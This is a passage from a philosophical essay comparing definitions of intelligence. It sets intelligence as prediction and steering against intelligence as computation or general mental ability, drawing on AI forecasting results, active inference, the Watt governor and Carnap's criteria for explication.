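Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, which explains why a thermostat can work without a model. It concerns agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. If the room is cold, turning on the heating is the right choice whether it succeeds 99 times in 100 or only slightly more often than doing nothing. Even perfect choices therefore don't show what the probabilities are. A thermostat is similar because it compares the room's temperature with the dial setting and makes one choice at a time.

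A thermostat needs to predict if it has to meet a deadline. Suppose the owner wants the living room at 20 degrees by seven in the morning and doesn't want to heat it any earlier than necessary. If the room is at 16 degrees and warms by 3 degrees an hour, the boiler should start at 5.40. Some modern thermostats make this prediction by learning how quickly a house warms up and calculating when to start. The strip in an old thermostat can't detect that the room is cold at seven until seven, when it is too late to heat the room in time.

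The theorem applies to Block's table, or at least to a table that lists the right action for a wide range of multi-step goals. Its assumptions concern only what an agent does, so it doesn't matter whether a brain, a program or a list produces the actions. An examiner could recover the sticky door's probability from the table as easily as from the robot. Yet the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a competent agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent must therefore require the agent itself to predict, which is a requirement about what happens inside it.

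## Forecasters and prediction without action

If any agent that can achieve many different goals must in some sense contain a model of its world, perhaps intelligence is only prediction, and steering is what people do with their predictions. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold a view close to this. On their view, a forecaster who never acts could be as intelligent as anyone.

### Intelligence as accurate prediction

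Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University proposed in 2022 that intelligence is, approximately, accurate prediction. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) develops the proposal. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to separate a pattern from the context in which one learned it and make accurate predictions in other contexts. It also includes transforming things in the mind and comparing the results, as when someone imagines turning a sofa to see whether it will fit through a door.

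Their first argument is that nerves and muscles take time to work, so an animal that only reacted to fast changes would always react too late. Anti-aircraft gunners have the same problem. If a plane flies at 150 metres a second and a shell takes ten seconds to reach it, the gunner has to aim 1,500 metres ahead. A lion likewise has to anticipate an antelope's next turn, or it will tire before it catches anything.

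Their second argument is that some obstacles require more accurate predictions than others. A felled tree stays where it is, and an antelope can get past it in several ways. The antelope has to predict more accurately to deal with a predator, because the predator also makes predictions and only a few responses to it will work. By "accurate" Tjøstheim and Stephens mean both right about the kind of thing that will happen and specific about the details. A lion that expects antelopes at the waterhole this morning predicts more accurately than one that expects some animal today, if the antelopes come.

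Tjøstheim and Stephens also distinguish how intelligent an animal is from how general its intelligence is. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, plucks their webs in different rhythms until it finds one that calms the web's owner, and it can take a detour towards prey it can no longer see. But it seems to learn very little, so they regard it as highly intelligent within a narrow range. City finches did better than country finches at solving problems and at dropping a rule that no longer got them food, which Tjøstheim and Stephens take as a sign of more general intelligence.

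In both arguments, prediction is valuable because of what it enables an animal to do. A spider that foresaw every movement of its prey but never left its perch would starve. The arguments are therefore at least as good a case for equating intelligence with prediction used to control action as for equating it with prediction alone. Tjøstheim and Stephens say only that prediction approximates intelligence, and they admit that it doesn't cover self-control, motivation or practical skill.

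Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, mentions another argument, from David Gamez, that many intelligence tests are tests of prediction because people have to give the next item in a series of numbers or shapes. But these questions don't involve a future event. The person has to work out which item fits the rule, which could just as well be called reasoning.

### A woman, a market and a language model

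Most people would call a woman intelligent if she gave excellent probabilities for elections, harvests and wars, even if she never acted on them. A steering theorist can agree, and say that the forecaster would steer well if she cared to, just as the idle schoolboy would solve the puzzles if he tried.

The case is harder if she couldn't use her forecasts even if she wanted to. Ben would be an example if he badly wanted to catch his flight but could only pick a route to the airport at random, despite knowing the chances of all three. He would have the knowledge but lack something else we normally expect of an intelligent person.

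Accurate forecasts can also be a poor guide to decisions. Suppose 200 people go to a hospital, half of them seriously ill. Eighty of the serious cases and 20 of the mild ones come by ambulance, and the rest come by car. Among the seriously ill, 10 per cent of those who come by ambulance die, compared with 20 per cent of those who come by car. Among the mild cases, 1 per cent die either way. A forecaster who knows only how each patient arrived should give the ambulance patients an 8.2 per cent chance of dying and the car patients 4.8 per cent. These forecasts are accurate, but a seriously ill man who took them as advice would go by car and double his risk. To steer the outcome, he needs to know how his own chance of dying depends on which he chooses.

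Stock prices also act as forecasts. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a high share price before a company reports its results suggests good news, and that prices also indirectly predict things such as crop yields. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by buying into Bank of America when others were pessimistic about it, but even then he out-predicted the market on only one company. Someone who equates intelligence with accurate prediction has to call the market intelligent, at least narrowly. Chen objects that weather forecasting systems would then count as intelligent too.

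The market has no aim of its own, but its prices are accurate because traders want the profit from correcting them. If no trader wanted money, the prices would contain very little information about companies or crops. So the market predicts without steering, but its predictions depend on traders who act to make money.

Language models are closer to pure predictors, at least at first. In the main stage of training, a model assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word in a text, and a logarithmic score rewards it for giving a high probability to the right one. This makes it good at predicting what people write, which may not be true or wise. If a model trained only on beginners' chess games predicts them perfectly, it predicts their blunders too, and someone who plays the moves it rates most likely will play like a beginner. The model may have learned enough about chess to play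 better, but something has to make it favor winning moves over typical ones. Developers do something similar when they train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, so today's chatbots are no longer trained only to predict.

### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Developers now use language models to forecast real events and compare the models with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

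AI systems have quickly caught up with human forecasters. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said that people were still ahead and projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed on the institute's own test. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

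The claim of parity is less secure than the headlines suggest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since it sells superforecasters' work, but it is right that the AI systems and the superforecasters didn't answer the same questions at the same time.

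Another doubt concerns what the test measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates the rest from databases. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in a forum post that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had done worse on these questions than the price they were given, and that none had reliably done better. Someone could have beaten most of them on these questions by copying the price, without understanding what was being asked. The Metaculus Cup doesn't resolve the doubt either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

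Even if AI systems match the best people on ordinary questions, they may be worse at conditional ones, which matter for steering. An example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

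Conditional forecasts can mislead as the hospital figures can, because a bad economy may cause a party's victory instead of resulting from it. The institute is therefore testing the systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what changes as a result. An AI system that did as well on these questions as on ordinary ones would have most of what it needs to choose actions, but it would still need a way to rank the results.

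### From forecast to benefit

Chen thinks this missing step is the main weakness of defining intelligence as prediction. If someone allows 30 minutes for the walk to school and finds after 20 that he is only halfway there, prediction explains how he knows he will be late, but not why he starts to run. Similarly, if two people predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, the other gets wet even though their predictions were equally good.

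Chen's alternative is the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." Chen divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive kinds. In spontaneous prediction, which needs no outside trigger, a person uses what they already know to work out the consequences of possible actions, and revises the probabilities as new information arrives. Reactive prediction is the quick recognition of a familiar pattern, such as seeing a pen roll towards the edge of a table and knowing it will fall. It gives a single answer and ends when the event does. An examiner should therefore allow plenty of time when testing spontaneous prediction and very little when testing reactive prediction.

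The distinction is useful, but Chen's category of reactive prediction is very broad. It includes an AI model labelling what is already in a picture. If that counts as prediction, almost any fast response to an input could count too.

Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. A student who can find ten solutions to a problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who can find only one, which is how Chen explains the link between creativity and intelligence. The benefit may go to someone else, such as the person's family. In Chen's example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other books olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. Aristotle told much the same story about the philosopher Thales.

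Gambling separates the two abilities more cleanly. Suppose two gamblers both know that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a careless bookmaker offers even odds. One stakes a fifth of her money on heads each time and the other stakes half. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the first has turned £100 into about £750 and the second has about £3 left, although they made the same predictions. The second gambler's plan could still suit someone who cared only about the average over all possible results, because a few enormous fortunes pull that average up. Whether a gambler benefits from a prediction therefore depends on what she wants.

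Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is nearly 16 doublings, so he must have bet boldly as well as forecasting well. He was probably also lucky, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and any ranking of gamblers by return has lucky ones near the top.

Gainability is mostly the same as steering, but Chen adds the requirement that the benefit come *from* the prediction. This excludes a thermostat, natural selection and a man who stays dry only because he always carries an umbrella. A definition based only on success has trouble excluding them. But Chen also says that someone who predicts poorly and thinks of many possible actions would still be highly intelligent. That is hard to reconcile with the definition, since such a person has few accurate predictions to benefit from.

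Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide use are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. The claim about spontaneous prediction already looks doubtful. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, who co-founded the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced models can pose their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. He has a product to sell, but outsiders could check his claim. The claim about gainability is harder to judge. When an AI system's forecasts earn money, the money goes to its owners, and Chen counts a benefit to others only if the agent values them. The definition gives no way to decide whether a program values anything.

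### Does a predictor need a body?

Poth and colleagues also conclude that prediction is not enough, but they want to add a body suited to its surroundings. Mistakes use up an animal's energy and time, so knowing where food is doesn't help if a competitor gets there first. The animal also has to apply general knowledge to particular situations, a step they call re-concretisation. A New Caledonian crow that knows tools can reach hidden food may bend a wire into a hook when it can't find a ready-made one. A language model trained on a great deal of text about dancing can only describe the steps of a salsa, but a ballet dancer learns it quickly because she can feel her own balance and her partner's lead.

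This is a good reason to think that having a body improves many predictions, but a weaker reason to count having a body as part of intelligence. If the dancer breaks her leg, she can't dance for some months, but she is no less intelligent.

Poth and colleagues argue that AI systems transfer their skills poorly because they produce an output and then do nothing until the next input, so they get no feedback from the world while they work. Since then, AI systems have learned to win unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by trying moves and seeing what happens, even though they have no body and can only press a few keys. Their success may come partly from training on similar games, but it still suggests that acting and getting feedback helps, and that a body is only one way to make this possible.

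### Choosing what to find out

Forecasters also have to act to get good evidence. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction requires steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes takes a new theory, which requires experiments, and a physicist halfway through building her apparatus may discover that she needs stronger magnets and has to change her plan. They also count choosing what to think about, and in what order, as steering.

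Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* illustrates this with an account of asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that colds would become half as common by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. It was also looking into whether a type of air cleaning could spread to ordinary homes, though nobody had told it to read about air cleaning. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent.

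A guessing game shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. A prize is in one of eight boxes, and a player may ask three yes-or-no questions before guessing. If she asks each time whether the prize is in one half of the remaining boxes, she will always find it. If she asks about one box at a time, her chance of success is only one half, even if she reasons perfectly from the answers. She has a three in eight chance of finding the prize with her questions, and otherwise has to guess among the five remaining boxes. Choosing good questions is steering, because it makes an outcome she wants, an accurate final guess, more likely.

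Yudkowsky and Soares are right that anyone who has to find her own evidence in limited time can't predict very well without steering, but the two abilities are still different. If the player passes her three answers to a friend, the friend can make an equally good guess without choosing any questions. Kelvin's tide predictor forecast high water for years without choosing anything. Kelvin did the steering when he decided which oscillations to include. The two abilities usually occur together because each helps the other, but they can be tested separately.

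A forecaster who does nothing about wars or harvests still decides what to read, whom to ask and which of her assumptions to check. If "the ability to predict" includes these decisions, a definition of intelligence as prediction alone already includes a good deal of steering, though only towards accurate forecasts.

### Making predictions come true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, a theory meant to explain steering as a kind of prediction. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to keep its errors small. It can do so by changing its predictions to match the world, or by moving the body to steer the world toward them.

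Poth and colleagues explain the idea with a temperature controller. One can interpret its setting of 20 degrees as a prediction and a reading of 17 as an error, which the heating then removes. Similarly, a mammal's brain compares signals from the body with the temperature it expects and makes the animal shiver or sweat.

The theory seems to give the wrong result for the woman who expects to miss her flight and dawdles over breakfast, since she makes her prediction come true. Its defenders avoid this by putting her preferences into her expectations. Suppose the part of her brain that controls her actions "expects" her to catch the flight with probability 0.99, whatever she would forecast if asked. The theory measures surprise by the negative logarithm of the probability, so catching the flight would surprise her by about 0.01 bits and missing it by 6.6 bits. If she takes the train, her chance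 of arriving in time is 0.9 and her average surprise is about 0.7 bits. If she takes the bus, her chance is 0.4 and her average surprise is about 4 bits, so she should take the train to keep surprise low.

Someone who gave catching the flight a higher utility than missing it would make the same choice. In this simple version of the theory, the logarithm of these special expectations works exactly like a utility function. In fuller versions, agents also prefer actions that reduce uncertainty, which helps to explain curiosity. But the woman now has two probabilities for catching the flight. Her forecast, which has to be accurate, is 0.9 if she takes the train. The expectation that guides her actions is 0.99 and doesn't have to be accurate.

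The best-known objection to active inference is that if all we wanted was to avoid prediction errors, we could find a dark, quiet room where nothing happened and stay there. The philosopher Andy Clark, who is sympathetic to the theory, asks why we don't do this until we grow weak and die.

Defenders reply that evolution built organisms to expect what keeps them alive. An animal without such expectations would have left few descendants. A hungry animal "expects" to have food in its stomach, so its prediction error grows the longer it stays in the dark room, and it can reduce that error only by going out to find food. This answers the objection as far as behaviour is concerned.

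But the reply works only if the animal keeps expecting food despite all the evidence that it won't get any. A good predictor in an empty room would normally revise its forecast and predict hunger. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list. The hungry animal needs both an accurate forecast that there will be no food in the room, like the detective's list, and a fixed "expectation" of being fed, like the shopper's list, that makes it leave. Both can be called predictions, but the second functions as a goal.

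## Whether the definitions compete and how to choose between them

In his theory, Friston tries to explain steering as a kind of prediction. A simpler way to reconcile the two definitions of intelligence is to say that a mind steers outcomes by calculating. If that is right, people who argue over the definitions may only be describing different things, one the process and the other its result.

### Means and result

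In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." Suppose a woman wants to sail across an estuary to a jetty directly opposite. She needs strong arms, a sound boat and some wind. She also has to work out that the crossing will take half an hour, that the tide runs at two kilometres an hour, and that if she points the boat straight across she will land a kilometre from the jetty. Only these calculations count as intelligence under McCarthy's definition.

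The definition excludes muscles, money and calculations that don't help anyone achieve anything. It doesn't specify which calculations are intelligent. McCarthy admitted that a solid definition still had to refer to human intelligence, because nobody could yet characterise these calculations in general. He also thought it was a mistake to expect a yes or no answer to whether a machine is intelligent. Intelligence involves many mechanisms, and he was willing to call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively with the few that researchers understood.

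The neuroscientist David Marr separated means from results more exactly in his book *Vision* (1982). He described information-processing systems at three levels, using a cash register as one example. The top level covers what the register does, which is to add prices, and why adding is the right thing to do. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, and the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for together or in two lots. The middle level covers the notation and the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The bottom level covers the toothed wheels or transistors. Marr called the top level "computational", which is confusing here because that level concerns the task, not the steps of the calculation.

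At the top level, the sailor's task is to reach the jetty whatever the tide is doing. At the middle level, she might do a sum on a chart, follow a rule of thumb or go by feel. People who define intelligence as steering are interested in the top level, and those who define it as following rules in the middle one. Both descriptions can be true of her at the same time.

The two definitions still compete, because a definition has to settle what makes someone intelligent. The answer matters for systems that may fit one definition but not the other. Ned Block's enormous table of replies does the same task as a person by a completely different procedure, and a program that proves theorems may have an ingenious procedure but no goal outside mathematics.

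Marr's levels also don't fit the dispute perfectly. Calculation isn't always just the means of doing a task, since adding is both the cash register's task and something its parts do. And *g* doesn't belong to any level, because it summarises differences between people.

### Life as computation

Agüera y Arcas accepts a version of both views. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he defines intelligence in terms of predicting and influencing the future, and argues that brains and life itself are computational.

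His argument about life comes from von Neumann, who reasoned in the 1940s that an organism must contain three things to copy itself: instructions for its own construction, machinery that carries them out, and a way of copying the instructions for its offspring. Biologists later found that DNA holds the instructions and that ribosomes, which make proteins, do the building. Agüera y Arcas concludes that von Neumann's constructor is a universal Turing machine that works on atoms instead of marks. That goes too far if he means that anything that reproduces must be able to run every program, because in 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a small pattern on a grid that copies itself from its own instructions and can do almost nothing else.

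His other main point is that what something does can be separated from how it does it. Our cells can make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, with oxygen, or without it when we exercise too hard for our lungs to keep up. The rest of the body can use the ATP either way. Similarly, he thinks brains and silicon chips can both be intelligent.

This is a good reason to define intelligence at Marr's top level, but not to include computation in the definition. If all living matter computes, computing doesn't distinguish a mind from a kidney. Only the part of the definition about predicting and influencing the future could do that. Agüera y Arcas applies the word "intelligent" to life in general, but even he needs something other than computation to explain why a person is more intelligent than a bacterium.

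### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder doubted that minds compute at all. His 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* relies on the example of an eighteenth-century device that kept steam engines running at the steady speed cotton mills needed, despite changes in steam pressure and load.

*What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post about the paper, describes two ways to keep the engine at the speed the mill needs. In one, a person or a computer measures the engine's speed, compares it with the speed needed, works out how far to turn the steam valve, turns it, and starts again. Each round takes time, so every correction is a little out of date.

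James Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a weight at the end. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the valve. When it slows down, they sink and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical satisfies

cos θ = *g* ÷ (*l*ω²),

where *g* here is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms 40 centimetres long therefore settle at about 52 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 63 degrees when it turns 70 times.

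Van Gelder argued that the governor regulates the engine without computing or representing anything, and that minds may be more like governors than like Turing machines. One reply is that the arms represent the engine's speed, since anyone who knows the formula can work out the speed from their angle. Bechtel defends this kind of reply in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, and thinks that people who claim to have eliminated internal representations are mistaken.

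*What else could it be?* answers on van Gelder's behalf that a correlation isn't a representation. People eat more ice cream when there are more accidental deaths, but ice cream doesn't represent death. The formula also fails when the engine's speed changes suddenly, because the arms take time to fall. Neither point is very strong. Nothing uses ice cream sales to keep track of deaths, whereas the governor works only because the arms' angle follows the engine's speed. A short lag doesn't rule out representation either, since a fuel gauge that lags a little still represents the fuel level.

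Eliasmith (1997) replies differently in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*. He grants that the governor represents nothing, but objects that van Gelder treats computing as manipulating symbols, while many neuroscientists say that any physical device computes if its states cause one another in an orderly way. He also finds it unclear how a brain is supposed to resemble a governor. When van Gelder turns to human thought, he does allow representations. His main example of thinking without computing is a model of how someone decides to eat, which its designers describe as computation.

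If "computation" is as broad as this, the governor computes, but so does a ball rolling into a valley. No discovery could then show that brains don't compute, so the word adds nothing to a definition of intelligence. If "computation" means manipulating symbols, the word adds something, but the definition might exclude us. If neuroscientists found that brains work like very complicated governors, McCarthy's definition would imply that people have no intelligence. Nobody would believe that, so people would drop "the computational part" and keep the rest.

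Another sense of "calculation" falls between these extremes. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks the case against computation relies too heavily on intuitions about simple devices like the governor, and suggests thinking about analogue computers instead. His example is the MONIAC, a machine that models a national economy with water flowing through tanks and pipes. It has no symbols or separate steps, but economists could calculate with it, much as sailors could rely on Kelvin's tide predictor. On this view, a physical process calculates if its quantities stand for other quantities and something uses them that way.

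Brains may well calculate in this sense, but we have to study them to find out. If we define intelligence by what it achieves, we can judge whether a brain is intelligent before we know the answer, which we can't do if the definition requires calculation.

### Carnap's four criteria

As Chen explains, Carnap saw defining a word like "intelligence" as explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves inquiry better. He thought that people who argue about which definition is true have misunderstood this task. There is no clear-cut right answer, but one replacement can be more satisfactory than another, and *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) gives four criteria for judging them.

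- Similarity to ordinary use: one should be able to use the new concept in most cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed. "Fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a concept that leaves them out.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept should be clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules.
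- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state many general laws or theorems. Zoologists can say far more about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills than about everything that swims in the sea.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Chen shows why similarity matters by imagining that someone defines intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what anybody meant by the word.

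Pei Wang applied the criteria to intelligence in 2019. Legg and Hutter record his definition of it as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources." He meant that the system has limited processing power, has to work in real time and must deal with tasks that nobody prepared it for. He thought this was close to ordinary use, because we are reluctant to call a program intelligent if it runs the same fixed procedure every time. He also thought it more fruitful than defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve, because that approach encourages researchers to write a separate program for each problem and leaves them without a general theory. His definition excludes pocket calculators and thermostats because they never adapt, and AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power.

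Chen used the same four criteria but defined intelligence differently, as predicting accurately and benefiting from the predictions. This isn't surprising, since Carnap didn't specify how much similarity to ordinary use to trade for fruitfulness. His criteria can rule out the sprinter without settling whether Wang's or Chen's definition is better.

### Applying the criteria

People call someone intelligent for following a difficult argument, learning a language in a year or seeing through a confidence trick. Defining intelligence as general mental ability covers nearly all of these uses, while defining it as skill at arithmetic covers very few. Defining it as predicting and steering outcomes covers most of them, but sometimes awkwardly, since one has to describe a mathematician who suddenly sees why there is no largest prime as steering towards a proof. This definition also departs from ordinary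 use by counting a thermostat as slightly intelligent. Carnap would allow that if the new definition were useful enough, as it was when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish.

Arithmetic and computation in Turing's sense are exact, but "mental ability" is not, and Chen makes a similar complaint about "understand" and "learn well" in the *Cambridge Dictionary*'s definition. Psychologists can be more exact by using *g*, but they have to estimate it from particular tests given to a particular group of people. "A wide range of environments" is also vague, and Legg and Hutter's formula makes it exact only after someone has chosen a universal machine. Carnap wanted exactness so that a concept could be connected with well-developed theories, and the steering definition still does this well by linking intelligence to probability, utility and complexity.

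How fruitful each definition is depends on what one wants to find laws about. General mental ability has been very fruitful in research on people, but what psychologists have learned about it may not hold for anything else. McCarthy gives the example of repeating a string of digits from memory. Children who can repeat long strings tend to do well at other mental tasks, but even an extremely limited computer can do this easily, so the test doesn't indicate general ability in a machine.

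Defining intelligence as steering outcomes supports theorems about agents in general. For example, Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent reveal how its environment behaves. Turing's concept of computation may be more fruitful, but its theorems are about what procedures can do, and they apply equally to clever and stupid procedures.

Defining intelligence as arithmetic is the simplest option, but that hardly helps it because Carnap ranked simplicity last among his criteria. The steering definition and *g* don't differ much in simplicity, since the first requires specifying goals, environments and some allowance for resources, and the second requires specifying tests and a population.

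Skill at arithmetic is a bad definition by these criteria. The choice between general mental ability and steering outcomes is less clear, and depends largely on whether someone wants to compare people with one another or with animals and machines.

Perhaps there is no need to choose. Carnap noticed that people who argued about the meaning of "probability" often had different concepts in mind. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, as when a historian says that Shakespeare probably wrote a certain scene. Others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap kept both concepts and gave them different names. One could do the same for intelligence, with one name for the ability that varies among people and another for the ability of any agent to predict and steer outcomes.

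Chen resists this because he thinks "intelligent" should have the same sense in "she is more intelligent than he" and "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one". Otherwise, he fears, people will constantly misunderstand one another. The danger is real, since newspapers report the IQ scores of AI systems as if they meant the same thing as a person's. But a single concept doesn't remove the danger if it fits one of the two comparisons badly. Using two names, as Carnap did, addresses the problem more directly.

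### What each definition implies about the test cases

The table applies the three readings of the calculation definition, and the prediction-and-steering definition, to the six original test cases and to two harder ones.

| Case | Skill at arithmetic | Any computation by rules | General mental ability | Prediction and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Highly intelligent | Intelligent | Not intelligent | Barely intelligent, if at all |
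| Thermostat | Not intelligent | Barely intelligent | Not intelligent | Steers one thing, predicts nothing |
| Chess program | Not intelligent, as nobody can ask it for a sum | Intelligent | Not intelligent, as it is too narrow | Intelligent, but only at chess |
| Calculating prodigy | Brilliant | Intelligent | Depends on her other abilities | Depends on her other abilities |
| Forecaster who never acts | Depends on her sums | Intelligent | Probably very intelligent | Predicts very well, steering unknown |
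| Person planning a journey | Depends on her sums | Intelligent | Intelligent | Intelligent |
| Natural selection | Not intelligent | Debatable | Not intelligent | Steers widely but slowly, predicts nothing |
| Block's table | As good as its entries | Barely intelligent | Passes tests without working anything out | Gets results, but doesn't itself predict |

Someone who agrees with Hauser that a calculator's sums are mental could also give the calculator a little credit in the fourth column. The third column isn't very useful because almost everything in it qualifies.

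Defining intelligence as general mental ability or as steering gives fairly similar results for the people in the table. Under either definition, the traveller is intelligent and the prodigy's sums alone don't make her a genius. The definitions differ over the forecaster. A psychologist who saw only her forecasts would probably rate her highly, while a steering theorist would want to know whether she could use them. The psychologist's view seems closer to the ordinary use of the word, because few people would think the forecaster had become less intelligent if illness left her able only to dictate her forecasts.

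The disagreements are mostly about things that aren't people. The chess program is the most interesting case because people once regarded playing chess well as a mark of a fine mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car couldn't make a legal chess move even with a board in view of its camera. Anyone who requires general ability has to exclude both, while a steering theorist can say that each is good at one thing.

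McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part" of an ability, but he didn't think that more computation meant more intelligence. He thought chess programs used huge amounts of computation to make up for a lack of understanding, and he compared people who worked on winning matches to geneticists who bred fruit flies for races. If a computer needed far more computation than a person to play equally well, he took this as evidence that its designers hadn't understood the mechanisms that make people efficient.

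It can be hard to tell which of two programs computes more. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero was far more selective about which positions it examined, but it did much more arithmetic on each one. It won with less calculation if one counts positions, but probably not if one counts multiplications.

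A steering theorist who requires an intelligent system to make predictions itself will deny that natural selection and Block's table are intelligent. One who doesn't require this has to accept that evolution is somewhat intelligent, which many people will find harder to believe than the same claim about a chess program.

### No correct definition and no single scale

Legg and Hutter share Carnap's doubt that any definition is objectively correct. They arrived at theirs by looking for features that recur in the definitions they had collected. They found that intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with its surroundings, relates to success at some goal, and depends on adapting to different goals and surroundings. They left out learning and understanding because these help an agent succeed and so are already implicit in the definition.

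This method favours steering more than it seems to. A psychologist could argue the reverse, that achieving goals is implicit in general mental ability because people who reason and learn well tend to achieve more of their goals. Both arguments treat one thing as basic and the other as following from it, without a reason for the choice. No answer is the correct one, but some are better than others, as the 100-metre definition shows.

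Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any definition of intelligence can place systems on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Their own definition, "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information", is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that it yields such a scale. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and they see no way to list and weight them that isn't arbitrary. One model might give a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give it a very different score.

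Suppose one agent scores 9 out of 10 for navigation and 3 for language, while another scores 4 and 7. If the two skills count equally, the first agent has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If language counts double, the second agent does, 6 to 5, even though neither agent has changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think human beings are not a very useful standard for intelligence. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would die at once in most of the universe. Judging a language model by how it performs when its computer is left in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they manage in the sea.

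Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is strongest for comparisons between very different things, such as an octopus and a chatbot, and weaker for comparisons between people. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but the correlations from which psychologists infer *g* are evidence against that view. A single number loses a lot of information about a person, but it keeps enough to be useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that the loss is large only to the extent that the correlations are weak.

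The objection also doesn't favour either definition. It counts equally against Legg and Hutter's single score and against giving a machine an IQ. Both definitions can be used without a scale, just as we can call people healthy without being able to say exactly how much healthier a man with a bad knee is than a man with mild asthma.

Some comparisons don't depend on how a scale weights different tasks. If one agent does at least as well as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher on any scale that gives that something any weight. Such clear cases are rarer than one might expect. Even a woman doesn't match a thermostat at everything, because it keeps a room at 20 degrees more steadily than she can by getting up to work the switch. A scale that counted only this would absurdly rank the thermostat above her, while any sensible scale would put her far ahead. But two sensible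 scales could easily disagree about whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess program.
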